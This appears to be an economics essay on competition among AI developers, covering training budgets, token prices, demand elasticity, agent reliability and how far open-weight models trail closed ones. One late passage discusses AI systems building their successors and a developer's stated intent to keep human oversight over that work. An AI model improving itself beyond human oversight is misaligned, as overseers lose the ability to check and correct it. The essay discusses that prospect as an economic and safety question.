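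A leader can also widen the gap by spending more. If it raises its budget from $1 billion to $10 billion while the follower stays at $100 million, the gap grows from one point to two. But the extra point costs $9 billion, so a larger technical lead doesn't necessarily increase profit.

### Ceilings, lock-in and secrets

The gap between leader and follower closes if performance reaches a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement was worth almost nothing. There can also be a ceiling because the task requires no more, as with a voice-controlled device that only has to recognise a fixed list of commands. If customers in the example have no use for performance above 10, the second tenfold gain brings the follower level with the leader. Quickly diminishing returns have a similar effect.

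Each task has its own ceiling, so both sides can be right about different customers. A company that uses AI to sort emails may already have all the performance it needs, while a drug developer may want every improvement. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, who think most organisations gain little from the newest model, are in effect claiming that most tasks are already close to their ceiling.

Leaders may keep their customers even after losing their technical lead, through what Pilz and his co-authors call winner-take-all effects. Their example is Google, which built its chatbot into its search engine and office software. Customers who rely on that software may not switch to an equally good chatbot. This integration helps Google more than it helps a developer that mostly sells tokens to other companies' software. Early profits can also pay for economies of scale.

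A small lead in model quality can be worth a lot to customers who compete directly with one another. A trading firm with a slightly faster system can take most of the profit from a price difference, and a lawyer needs a better argument than the other side's. Such customers have reason to keep paying for the best model even if the second best is very good.

The example also assumes that all developers get the same efficiency gains. In 2019 OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms, but it released almost no such information about GPT-4 in 2023. When developers keep their methods secret, rivals have to wait for a leak, hire someone who knows the methods or discover them independently. If the leader in the example kept the first tenfold gain to itself, it would reach 10 while the follower stayed at 8.

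Open-weight releases can reduce the leader's advantage. The example assumes that a developer can only use a model it can afford to train, but anyone can download an open-weight model. If another large developer released one with a performance of 9.5, the follower could use it immediately, even though its own budget would only be enough to train a model that reaches 8 or 9. The leader's advantage therefore depends on the best open-weight model available as well as on what each competitor can spend.

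### Why developers spend the savings

Dario Amodei applied much the same reasoning to DeepSeek in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025. He calls an efficiency gain a "compute multiplier" and writes that every frontier developer regularly finds such gains. Most are around 1.2-fold, some about 2-fold, and a few about 10-fold. He holds that developers put all the savings into training smarter models.

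His example has the same shape as the logarithm above. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If training became twice as efficient, a developer could reach 60% for $50 million. If it still spent $100 million, it would reach about 66% on the same curve.

Amodei expects the developer to spend even more than $100 million, which doesn't follow from the curve alone. On a logarithmic curve, a tenfold efficiency gain adds one point at every budget, but the next point still requires ten times the developer's current budget. If every point were worth the same amount of money, the developer would leave its budget unchanged. It would spend more only if later points were worth more than earlier ones.

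Suppose the leader would earn an extra $5 billion by moving from level 9 to level 10, and an extra $20 billion by moving from 10 to 11. At first, it spends $1 billion and reaches 9. Reaching 10 would cost another $9 billion, which isn't worth it for $5 billion. After a tenfold efficiency gain, $1 billion gets it to 10, and another $9 billion would get it to 11. That extra $9 billion would now earn $20 billion, so the developer spends ten times as much as before.

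Amodei believes that the economic value of smarter models grows in this way. Rising training budgets are evidence that developers and their investors agree with him, but they could be wrong. He was also writing to defend restrictions on chip sales to China, and he set aside whether DeepSeek threatened companies like his own. He explains why developers spend more as training gets cheaper, but doesn't establish that they earn the money back.

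He did argue that DeepSeek had changed the economics much less than investors thought. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls about fourfold a year. American developers had trained their comparable models up to a year earlier, and he judged DeepSeek's V3 to be about twofold worse. Together, these two factors would make it normal for V3 to cost one-eighth as much. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, far less than the billions that some comparisons implied. On this account, V3 was an ordinary follow-up to American models, 7 to 10 months behind them.

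Amodei accepts much of the commoditisation argument. He told ChinaTalk that several companies would soon produce models of that quality very cheaply, while several, probably including DeepSeek, would spend much more on stronger ones. He disagrees about whether the cheap models matter much once the stronger ones exist.

One of his predictions now looks too optimistic about the leading developers. He attributed R1's success to a temporary "crossover point". Training models to reason was so new, he argued, that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 brought huge gains, so several companies could afford to do it well. He expected this to end quickly as everyone spent more. Eighteen months later, OpenAI was still comparing the price and performance of its small Luna model with those of DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek may have fallen behind the best models, but it had stayed close enough to compete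 for ordinary work.

### Whether the race ever pays

Garicano and Saa-Requejo object that a developer has to spend each model's profits on the next one. A possible answer is to treat each model as a separate investment. A company can lose money every year even if every model is profitable, because it has to pay for each larger model before that model earns anything.

Suppose a developer trains a model one year and sells it the next, earning a gross profit of twice the training cost. Each new model costs three times as much as the last until the fourth year, when the cost stops rising. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

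| Year | Gross profit from the previous model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | +9 |

The developer loses $5 billion in three years, although each model earns back double its cost. From the second year on, the result is positive only if

gross profit per dollar of training > growth factor of training cost

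If training spending grows 2.4-fold a year, as Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite, a developer that keeps expanding must earn more than $2.40 the following year on each dollar of training to make a profit. The model pays for itself if each dollar brings in more than $1, ignoring interest and other expenses.

Whether the leader collects the $18 billion depends on who stops raising their budgets in the fourth year, and why. If only the leader stops, rivals can overtake it and it may never collect the money. If all developers stop because customers no longer want better models, performance has reached a ceiling and followers will catch up just when the leader hoped to collect. The leader does best if every developer runs short of money or chips while customers still want better models. Efficiency gains then continue to improve every developer's models, and a leader that outspends its rivals tenfold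 can stay ahead without increasing its budget.

Counting models separately can also make each one look more profitable than it is. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), in October before offering shares to the public. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates from it that more than 80% of the company's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Many customers moved from an older Claude model to a newer one, and some would have stayed if Anthropic had released nothing. The return on the new model is only the revenue that Anthropic would otherwise have lost or never won.

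If rivals would have taken those customers, the new model was worth building, but it mainly protected income Anthropic already had. This is close to what Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe, though Anthropic's revenue has also grown very fast. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had a positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, so the race doesn't always prevent a leader from making money. But six months is a short time to recover the cost of a model, and Azhar thinks the prospectus leaves open whether growth can pay for all the compute Anthropic has promised to buy.

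### One provider and two customers

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) argues formally that cheaper compute benefits an AI developer even when it hurts the firms that buy from the developer. The paper models one developer and two competing firms that build products on the developer's model. Its example is Harvey and Thomson Reuters, which both sell legal assistants based on OpenAI's models.

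Each firm improves the provider's model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on the firm's own data. The provider does this on its own computers and charges a fee for each unit of data. It also charges an inference fee each time a customer uses the finished product. If *V* is the amount of data that a firm uses, its product has quality

quality = base quality of the provider's model + *V*

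A firm attracts more customers if its product is better or cheaper, both in absolute terms and compared with its competitor's. Preparing the data costs the firm an amount proportional to *V*². The provider's cost of fine-tuning is *c* × *V*², where *c* stands for the price of compute. The two profits are

firm's profit = (product price − inference fee) × sales − fine-tuning fee × *V* − data preparation cost

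provider's profit = inference fees + fine-tuning fees − *c* × *V*² for each firm

The provider sets its two fees first. The firms then decide how much data to use, see each other's quality, and set their prices. Qian and his co-authors work backwards, starting with the prices the firms would choose for any given quality and ending with the fees that earn the provider the most.

They prove that a fall in *c* always raises the provider's profit and benefits consumers. It lowers the firms' profits if *c* starts high and raises them if *c* is already low.

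The firms can lose because a lower fine-tuning fee leads both to use more data. Each has to improve its product to keep up with the other, so both spend more on preparing data and neither gains an advantage. Better products also attract more customers, which brings the provider more inference revenue and may let it raise the inference fee. When compute is expensive, the firms use so little data that a lower fee saves them hardly anything, and the extra costs exceed the saving.

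The following table shows the model's solution for one set of made-up values, in which the two firms compete more on quality than on price. The units are arbitrary.

| Compute cost *c* | Data per firm | Fine-tuning fee | Provider's profit | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.031 | 0.44 | 361 | 48.8 |
| 2 | 0.067 | 0.28 | 395 | 45.4 |
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.15 | 421 | 46.1 |

When *c* falls from 10 to 2, the provider earns about 9% more and each firm about 7% less. When *c* falls to zero, the firms recover a little but still earn less than they did when *c* was 10.

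The model's weakness is that the provider has no rival, so Harvey can't threaten to move to Anthropic or build on an open-weight model. With *c* at 2, about 95% of the provider's profit comes from inference fees, and in the model, inference costs the provider nothing. If a second provider offered an equally good base model, the two would undercut each other until the inference fee was close to zero, and most of that profit would disappear. A provider with a better base model could still charge for the difference.

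The model also leaves out two of the main ways in which cheaper AI affects a developer. Only the cost of fine-tuning changes, so the result doesn't cover cheaper inference or cheaper training of the base model. This means that cheaper training can't bring a competitor into the modeled market. The model therefore helps explain what a developer could gain from cheaper compute once customers depend on that developer, but not whether they will become dependent. Cursor's move to open-weight models shows that a large customer may be able to switch.

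### Efficiency gains from the developer's own models

A leader may have another advantage if its models help find the next efficiency gain. Pilz and his co-authors write in a footnote that if models become good enough at research on chips or algorithms, large investors could run more and more of them as automated workers and improve their own efficiency further. Amodei suggests that a temporary lead could become lasting in this way, though he was writing about the United States and China, not competing companies.

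Developers already use AI for much of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Agents can now run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Anthropic uses the term "closing the loop" for a possible future stage in which models build and train their successors. The increase in code doesn't imply an equal increase in progress, because researchers still have to decide what to try and wait for enough compute to test it.

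A secret efficiency gain can be worth a lot to a developer even if its model doesn't improve. Suppose every developer spends $4 to serve a unit of AI output and competition holds the price at $5. If one developer halves its cost to $2, it earns $3 a unit instead of $1, because its rivals can't afford to cut their prices much. Once the rivals learn the method, competition can push the price down to about $3, and every developer earns $1 a unit again. This would explain OpenAI's reported secrecy about its own method for halving inference costs.

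How long developers can keep such secrets also determines whether AI-assisted research gives the leader a growing advantage or a fixed one. If, in the logarithmic example, the leader's methods become five times as efficient each year and rivals learn each new method a year late, secrecy adds log₁₀ 5, or about 0.7 points, to the leader's performance gap. The gap then stays constant, because old secrets leak as fast as the leader finds new ones. If AI raises the leader's efficiency gains to tenfold a year, secrecy adds 1 point instead, and the gap again stops growing. It keeps growing only if the leader's research keeps accelerating or some of its methods stay secret for good.

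Followers can use AI for research too. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to lower the cost of running its own models, but it also sells Sol, so rivals could use it on their own software if OpenAI's terms allowed it. A leader benefits more from its unreleased models and from having enough compute to run thousands of copies of them.

Anthropic has told investors that it depends on this kind of research. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to close the loop, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If he is right, Anthropic doesn't expect to be the only developer with this ability. The investment could then be necessary for survival without being especially profitable, like a new model that only stops customers from leaving.

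Anthropic added to its warnings in an amended prospectus on 2 November, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026). It wrote that its research had sped up considerably in the past without its noticing at the time, and that this could happen again. It also said that it might soon reach the level of AI-driven progress that its safety policy treats as a threshold. It based this on internal estimates and what it expects from its next models, and had concluded that no existing model had crossed the threshold.

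This could be advertising, since a prospectus is also meant to attract investors. Anthropic also has a reason to mention even unlikely risks, because warning of them protects it from lawsuits. Its admission that it failed to notice earlier accelerations is harder to explain as advertising. That failure also gives outsiders reason to be cautious about any estimate of how much faster AI makes Anthropic's research, including the company's own.

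Anthropic may also choose not to use this advantage fully. It told investors that it doesn't intend to let Claude design and improve frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. It also said it is considering changes to its safety policy to keep people in control. People would still have to understand and approve the work, which could limit how fast Anthropic improves its models. A competitor that required less oversight might find efficiency gains sooner, even if it started with a weaker model.

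## Whether lower prices raise total spending on models

Lower prices would harm closed developers much less if customers then spent more on AI in total. People who expect this often cite the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the English economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had soared after James Watt's steam engine reduced the coal needed for each job. Fortune (2026) reports that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, sees the same effect in AI. He thinks companies respond to cheaper tokens by running more agents rather than cutting their spending.

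### From coal to tokens

The paradox applies to spending only if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If the elasticity is the same at every price,

new spending ÷ old spending = (new price ÷ old price)^(1 − elasticity)

After an 80% price cut, spending falls by 55% if the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1, and rises to 2.2 times its earlier level if it is 1.5.

Spending on other goods has not always kept pace with their use. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, notes that use of artificial light grew 25,000-fold while revenue from it stayed flat as a share of GDP. Total spending on copper grew along with its use.

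Jevons studied coal consumption, and the closest equivalent in AI is compute use. That matters most to chip makers, while developers depend on what customers spend. Suppose the price of tokens halves and customers use 50% more of them, so spending falls by a quarter. If the price halved because each token now needs half the compute, compute use also falls by a quarter. If it halved because developers accepted thinner margins, they need 50% more compute to earn a quarter less revenue, so a price war can benefit chip makers while hurting developers.

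### What the spending data show

Three public sources are useful, though none covers the whole market. Ramp, an American company that provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenRouter is a gateway through which programmers can buy tokens from dozens of developers. Silicon Data publishes a daily index of the average price customers pay per million tokens across more than 400 models.

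The figures in the table come from Phillips's *The AI boom has a new complication* (2026), OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), and two monthly updates by Ramp's lead economist, Kharazian: *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) and *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026).

| Source | Average price per token | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | down 48% from late February to October | flat in August and September, up 1.65% in October and 0.6% in November |
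| OpenRouter | down 84% from early January to late November | up 8.4-fold over the same period, but lagging behind use since early October |
| Silicon Data | down 54% from late May to October | not measured |

Customers' token use was still growing quickly in the autumn. On Ramp, the average price fell about 21% in a month around October, so a 1.65% rise in spending means customers bought nearly 30% more tokens. On OpenRouter, paid use rose 39% between two four-week periods ending in mid-November, while spending hardly changed, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026). Thanksgiving probably lowered Ramp's November figure, but it doesn't explain the three months before.

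Each sample has its own bias. Ramp reports that more than 1,600 businesses use its token-tracking tool, which it sells as a way to reduce AI bills, so these businesses may watch their costs more closely than most. Kharazian acknowledges in *Cracks in the AI Thesis* that the sample also leans towards technology companies. Corporate card data miss large direct contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, and Tunguz notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes from such sales.

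OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions, direct purchases from developers and free models. Its users can compare hundreds of models in one place, and the research firm YipitData thinks they are probably more sensitive to price than other customers. OpenRouter has also grown, so some of the 8.4-fold rise must come from customers who used to buy their tokens elsewhere, which adds nothing to total spending on AI.

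Despite its name, Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index tracks the average price per million tokens, not total spending (Salas, *LLM Token Expenditure Index*). In June, Fortune cited it as evidence that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. If the index doubled, though, customers were paying twice as much for the average token, probably because they had moved to more expensive models. Total spending could have risen by more or less than that.

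### Three ways for an average price to fall

The average price falls if developers charge less, if customers move to cheaper models, or if customers use more cached input, which can cost 90% less than new text. These changes affect a closed developer very differently.

Suppose a company buys 100 million tokens a month from a closed developer at $1 per million, and each million costs the developer $0.40 to serve. Cached tokens sell for $0.10 per million and cost $0.04 per million to serve. In each of the last three rows of the table, the company's average price falls to $0.55 per million.

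| What changes | Developer's revenue | Serving cost | Gross profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $100 | $40 | $60 |
| The developer cuts its price to $0.55 | $55 | $40 | $15 |
| The company moves half its tokens to an open-weight model at $0.10 | $50 | $20 | $30 |
| The company's agents also reread 100 million cached tokens | $110 | $44 | $66 |

The developer loses three quarters of its gross profit from the price cut and half of it from the switch, but gains a tenth from the extra cached tokens. (Caching can also reduce its revenue, if the company starts to cache text that it used to send at full price.)

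On OpenRouter, caching and switching between models explain much of the fall. OpenRouter sorts API keys by how the software using them behaves. Software that behaves like an agent sent 79% of tokens in November, up from 19% in December 2025. The price for these tokens fell from $1.00 per million in early January to $0.12 in early November, while the price for software that behaves like a person typing only halved, from $0.82 to $0.41. Caching probably accounts for part of this difference, because agents send much more cached input and new input costs nearly eight times as much as cached input. Customers also switched to open-weight models, whose share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 31% to 73% in just under a year.

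List prices on OpenRouter moved much less. overfeed.news' *OpenRouter in November 2026* (2026) recorded the prices of 374 paid models every day that month and found that 83% never changed. The rest had 129 price cuts and 123 rises between them. These figures give a rarely used model as much weight as a popular one, and they miss price cuts that come as cheaper new models. Only 6% of closed models changed price between late August and mid-November, according to overfeed.news' *OpenRouter price changes* (2026), although OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models in that period.

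On Ramp, price cuts seem to matter more than customers trading down. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September Kharazian attributed the falling average to both. By December he thought price cuts better explained weak spending, partly because companies put more of their money into frontier models as they gain experience. Open-weight models received only about 1% of business spending on Ramp, not counting models that companies run themselves. Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which limit what larger airlines can charge even on routes where they carry few passengers.

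Ramp's 48% fall is therefore probably worse for closed developers than OpenRouter's 84% fall. Much of OpenRouter's fall comes from agents rereading cached text, which can add to a developer's revenue. A larger share of Ramp's comes from developers charging less for the same work.

### How much of the growth came from lower prices

Companies also used more tokens because models improved and because programmers started working with agents. Some of this would have happened at any price. Suppose that halving the price would, by itself, raise use by 50% and so reduce spending by a quarter. Over the same period, the spread of agents doubles use regardless of price. Use then triples and spending rises by 50%. An analyst who knows only the totals might calculate

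measured elasticity = log(growth in use) ÷ log(old price ÷ new price) = log 3 ÷ log 2 ≈ 1.6

The true elasticity in this example is about 0.6. If the price halves again but the spread of agents slows and adds only 20% to use, total use rises 1.8-fold and spending falls by 10%. The measured elasticity drops to about 0.85, even though customers respond to prices as they did before.

OpenRouter's widely quoted elasticity figures probably have this problem. They fell from 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth, up to 16 November. Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, traces them to a post on OpenRouter's blog about whether the Jevons paradox is holding. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that a 10% price cut raises use by nearly 80%. It is hard to believe that price alone had such an effect. A rapid spread of agents in the spring is a much more plausible explanation,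 and the later drop may mean only that this growth slowed. The latest figure is still slightly above 1, although Kedrosky describes the elasticity as falling ever closer to zero.

Tunguz gets elasticities of 4.3 for Ramp and 6.8 for OpenRouter by comparing growth in use with the fall in price. His numbers for Ramp are inconsistent. If customers bought 11.1 times as many tokens for 4.7 times as much money, the average price fell by 58%, not the 43% he uses. A 58% fall would give an elasticity of about 2.8, and even that estimate is correct only if lower prices caused all of the growth.

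*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses a better method, comparing sellers of the same model in OpenRouter data from 2025. When one host of an open-weight model cuts its price, the paper measures how much that host's sales rise from day to day. Improvements to the model can't explain the rise. The estimated elasticity is just above 1.

Some of those extra sales are taken from other hosts, so customers as a whole probably respond less to price, and Demirer and colleagues doubt that lower prices raise total spending in the short run. They say they can't fully rule out that hosts changed prices because demand for their services had changed, which would distort the estimate. Daily price changes also don't capture slower decisions, such as a company building a new product because tokens have become cheap enough. The elasticity over several years could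 be well above 1 even if the daily one is below it.

From 27 July to 14 August 2026, OpenAI sold two of its GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, at a large discount on OpenRouter and kept the larger Sol at full price. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, but only 1.1-fold for Sol. This comparison is close to an experiment, because general growth in AI use can't explain such a difference between models from the same developer.

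If Luna's discount was 80%, like the price cut that OpenAI announced on 30 July, spending on Luna rose about 2.8-fold. Use of Luna rose by slightly more than the 13-fold needed to restore OpenAI's gross profit in the earlier example. But OpenAI took most of its added share from other developers, so the discounts are good evidence that one developer can increase its revenue by undercutting its rivals, and much weaker evidence that customers would spend more if every developer cut its prices.

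### The $600 million price effect at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $17.0 billion in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's amended prospectus attributes the increase to higher use, partly offset by about $600 million from lower prices on new models and contractual discounts. This breakdown separates the effects of price and use better than an average price per token does.

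Without the price cuts and discounts, the tokens that Anthropic sold in the third quarter would have brought in about $17.6 billion. Increased use therefore added $6.0 billion to revenue, and lower prices took away $0.6 billion. Measured at the old prices, use grew by 52% while prices fell by about 3.4%. The simple formula gives an elasticity of about 12, which is implausibly high, so nearly all of the growth must have had causes other than lower prices.

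The price cuts could still have increased Anthropic's revenue and gross profit. They increased revenue if they caused at least $0.6 billion of the $6.0 billion in extra use. To increase gross profit, they had to cause more of it, because Anthropic has to pay to serve the extra tokens. If serving costs half of the old price, the cuts had to cause at least $1.2 billion of the extra use, or a fifth. That seems possible, but the prospectus gives no estimate of what customers would have bought at the old prices.

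Third-quarter results also reflect little of Anthropic's September price cuts, because they include only a month of Fable 5.1 and about a week of Opus 5.5. If customers moved to these models quickly, the price effect in the fourth quarter will be much larger than $600 million.

Tunguz uses an earlier price cut to argue that demand for Anthropic's models is elastic. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025 at a price that YipitData puts 67% below its predecessor's, and the company's quarterly sales growth then rose from 48% to 132%. But Opus 4.5 was also a better model, and agents overtook people as the largest users of tokens on OpenRouter the following February. Anthropic's revenue might have grown nearly as fast at the old price.

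Anthropic's 47% revenue growth in the third quarter and Ramp's flat spending in August and September can both be right, partly because Ramp misses many of Anthropic's largest sales. Quarterly totals also don't show when growth happened. In an invented example, if Anthropic had earned $3.0 billion in April, $3.8 billion in May, $4.8 billion in June and about $5.7 billion in each of the next three months, its revenue would have grown by 47% from one quarter to the next without growing after July. The fourth quarter will therefore be a better test of whether spending has stalled.

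### Who could spend more

Total spending depends heavily on a small number of companies. Kharazian calculates that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses. In October, these heavy users spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median company spent $16.32. Most are venture-backed technology, finance or technical services firms, so a fall in start-up funding could make many of them cut back at the same time.

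Companies that spend little could become a much larger market. SemiAnalysis estimated that the median Fortune 500 company spends well under $100 per employee a year. But Kharazian finds that growth in a typical company's AI spending slows from about 23.6% a month in its first year to 6.8% a month after a year and a half. Even the slower rate would more than double its spending in a year. Total spending through Ramp grew far more slowly than that in the autumn, which suggests that the heaviest users were slowing the total's growth.

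Most of the money still goes to programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October, down from a peak in the summer. Customer service's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This kind of new use fits the Jevons paradox, since a company may not let a chatbot answer every customer until each conversation costs very little. However, spending is so concentrated that a few large companies could account for the rise. Kharazian also expects customer service departments to choose cheap, fast models, which would bring closed developers less revenue per token than programming does.

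OpenRouter found that large companies tend to keep the money they save when tokens get cheaper, while growing companies whose main product relies on AI tend to use more tokens, according to a summary by the Chinese financial news site 中财网 (*AI用量暴增支出却近乎停滞 效率悖论考验AI投资回报*, 2026). If developers' future growth has to come from large, established companies, further price cuts may raise spending less than they did when start-ups were the main customers.

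Agents could change this if they worked around the clock without waiting for people. So far, Ramp's customers don't seem to use them that way. Stevens (2026) finds in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, much like their ordinary card spending. Sunday's share of the week's tokens fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026.

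This is compatible with OpenRouter's finding that agents use most of the tokens, because an employee can start an agent in the morning and supervise it all day. But it means demand still depends on how much work employees can hand over and check. Cheaper tokens let an employee run more agents but don't add time to review the results.

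## Whether buyers keep paying more for the best model

Employees have to check what agents produce, so a model that makes fewer mistakes saves staff time as well as tokens. This gives businesses a reason to pay extra for the best model. But the best closed models are only months ahead of models that anyone can download, and a few months' progress matters far more for some kinds of work than for others.

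### Why a small lead matters in long tasks

Suppose an agent has the same chance of success at every step, and one mistake ruins the whole job. Then

chance of finishing = (chance of success per step)^(number of steps)

A model that gets 99% of steps right looks almost as good as one that gets 99.9% right. The table compares the two as jobs get longer. The last column shows how many times as much as the weaker model the better one can cost per attempt before it costs more per finished job. This assumes that the buyer notices every failure at no cost and starts again.

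| Steps | Finishes at 99% per step | Finishes at 99.9% per step | Highest price multiple worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 94% | 99% | 1.06 |
| 100 | 37% | 90% | 2.5 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% | 92 |

The first two rows are close to real use. According to OpenRouter, its average conversation in October 2026 had 6 turns when the software behaved like a person typing and 112 when it behaved like an agent.

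The formula exaggerates the difference, because agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes. A model that errs in 1% of steps but repairs nine errors out of ten is as reliable as the better model in the table. Buyers can also check the work more often. If a test after every 20 steps catches any error, and the agent redoes only those steps, the better model is worth 20% more per step. Frequent checks are easier with code, which a programmer can often test automatically, than with a legal brief.

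Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months, and that closed models can therefore handle tasks 1.74 times as long. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model can handle a given length if it completes half of the tasks of that length. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from early 2026, could handle tasks of about 12 hours. If each model makes mistakes at a constant rate, an open-weight model 4.4 months behind Opus would complete 30% of 12-hour tasks, compared with 50% for Opus. On one-hour tasks, the figures would be 90% and 94%.

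Mozilla concludes that either an open-weight or a closed model can do tasks that take less than eight hours. That seems too generous, since by the same calculation the open-weight model would fail at more than half of eight-hour tasks. The conclusion is much more plausible for short, repetitive work. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, expects open models to spread fastest in such work (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, 2026).

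### How far behind open-weight models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses an index of general tests to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka finds the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 93 days old. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

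Other estimates range from four to ten months. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on general capability between January and May 2026. The gap is wider on cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) found that the best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was level with the closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. The longest estimate for a single model comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about 8 months behind the leading American models.

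The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about as good as closed models released only two months earlier. CAISI picked its own tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. The table compares V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on six of CAISI's nine tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96% | 96% |
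| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages, not public) | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% |

Both models score so close to 100% in mathematics that the test can hardly measure a difference between them. The gaps are largest on the two private tests and on hacking. Secrecy may partly explain this, because developers can train a model on questions like those in a public test, deliberately or by accident, which raises its score more than its general ability. But CAISI took the hacking challenges from a public platform, so secrecy can't explain all of the pattern. Hacking and translating whole programs also take many steps, so small differences in reliability add up.

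CAISI combines the scores with a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then rescales ability so that every 200 extra points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

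CAISI is an American agency judging a Chinese competitor, but an independent analysis on the forum LessWrong reaches a similar conclusion. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. The longer estimate is probably the better guide to what buyers experience, because a business's own work is more like a private benchmark in that no developer has trained on it.

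The size of the gap also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has fallen a day further behind every day since. A measurement on a single day depends on who released a model last, so an average over several months smooths out this effect.

It is harder to say whether the gap is closing. Mozilla finds that the length of task open-weight models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones, which would close the gap within a year. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the average lag instead grew from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. On hacking, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs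 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this gap had "broadly held" by December. Most of this evidence fits a fairly steady lag of several months better than rapid convergence.

### How followers catch up

Followers stay this close with far less compute. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind GLM) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

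A rough calculation shows how long a lag this might cause. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If leaders and followers increase theirs at the same rate,

lag in years = log(leader's effective compute ÷ follower's) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would be about 10 months behind. To be only 5 months behind, it would have to get about three times as much out of each unit of compute as the leader does, which would reduce the gap in effective compute from tenfold to roughly threefold.

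Copying published methods helps developers catch up. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, even though little information about it was public.

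Researchers also spread knowledge when they change jobs, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But some move to the leading developers, which can pay more and also read their rivals' papers. Epoch AI therefore doubts that job moves or published papers do much to offset a tenfold difference in compute. After learning a method, a follower may need about three months for a new training run, while the leader keeps improving.

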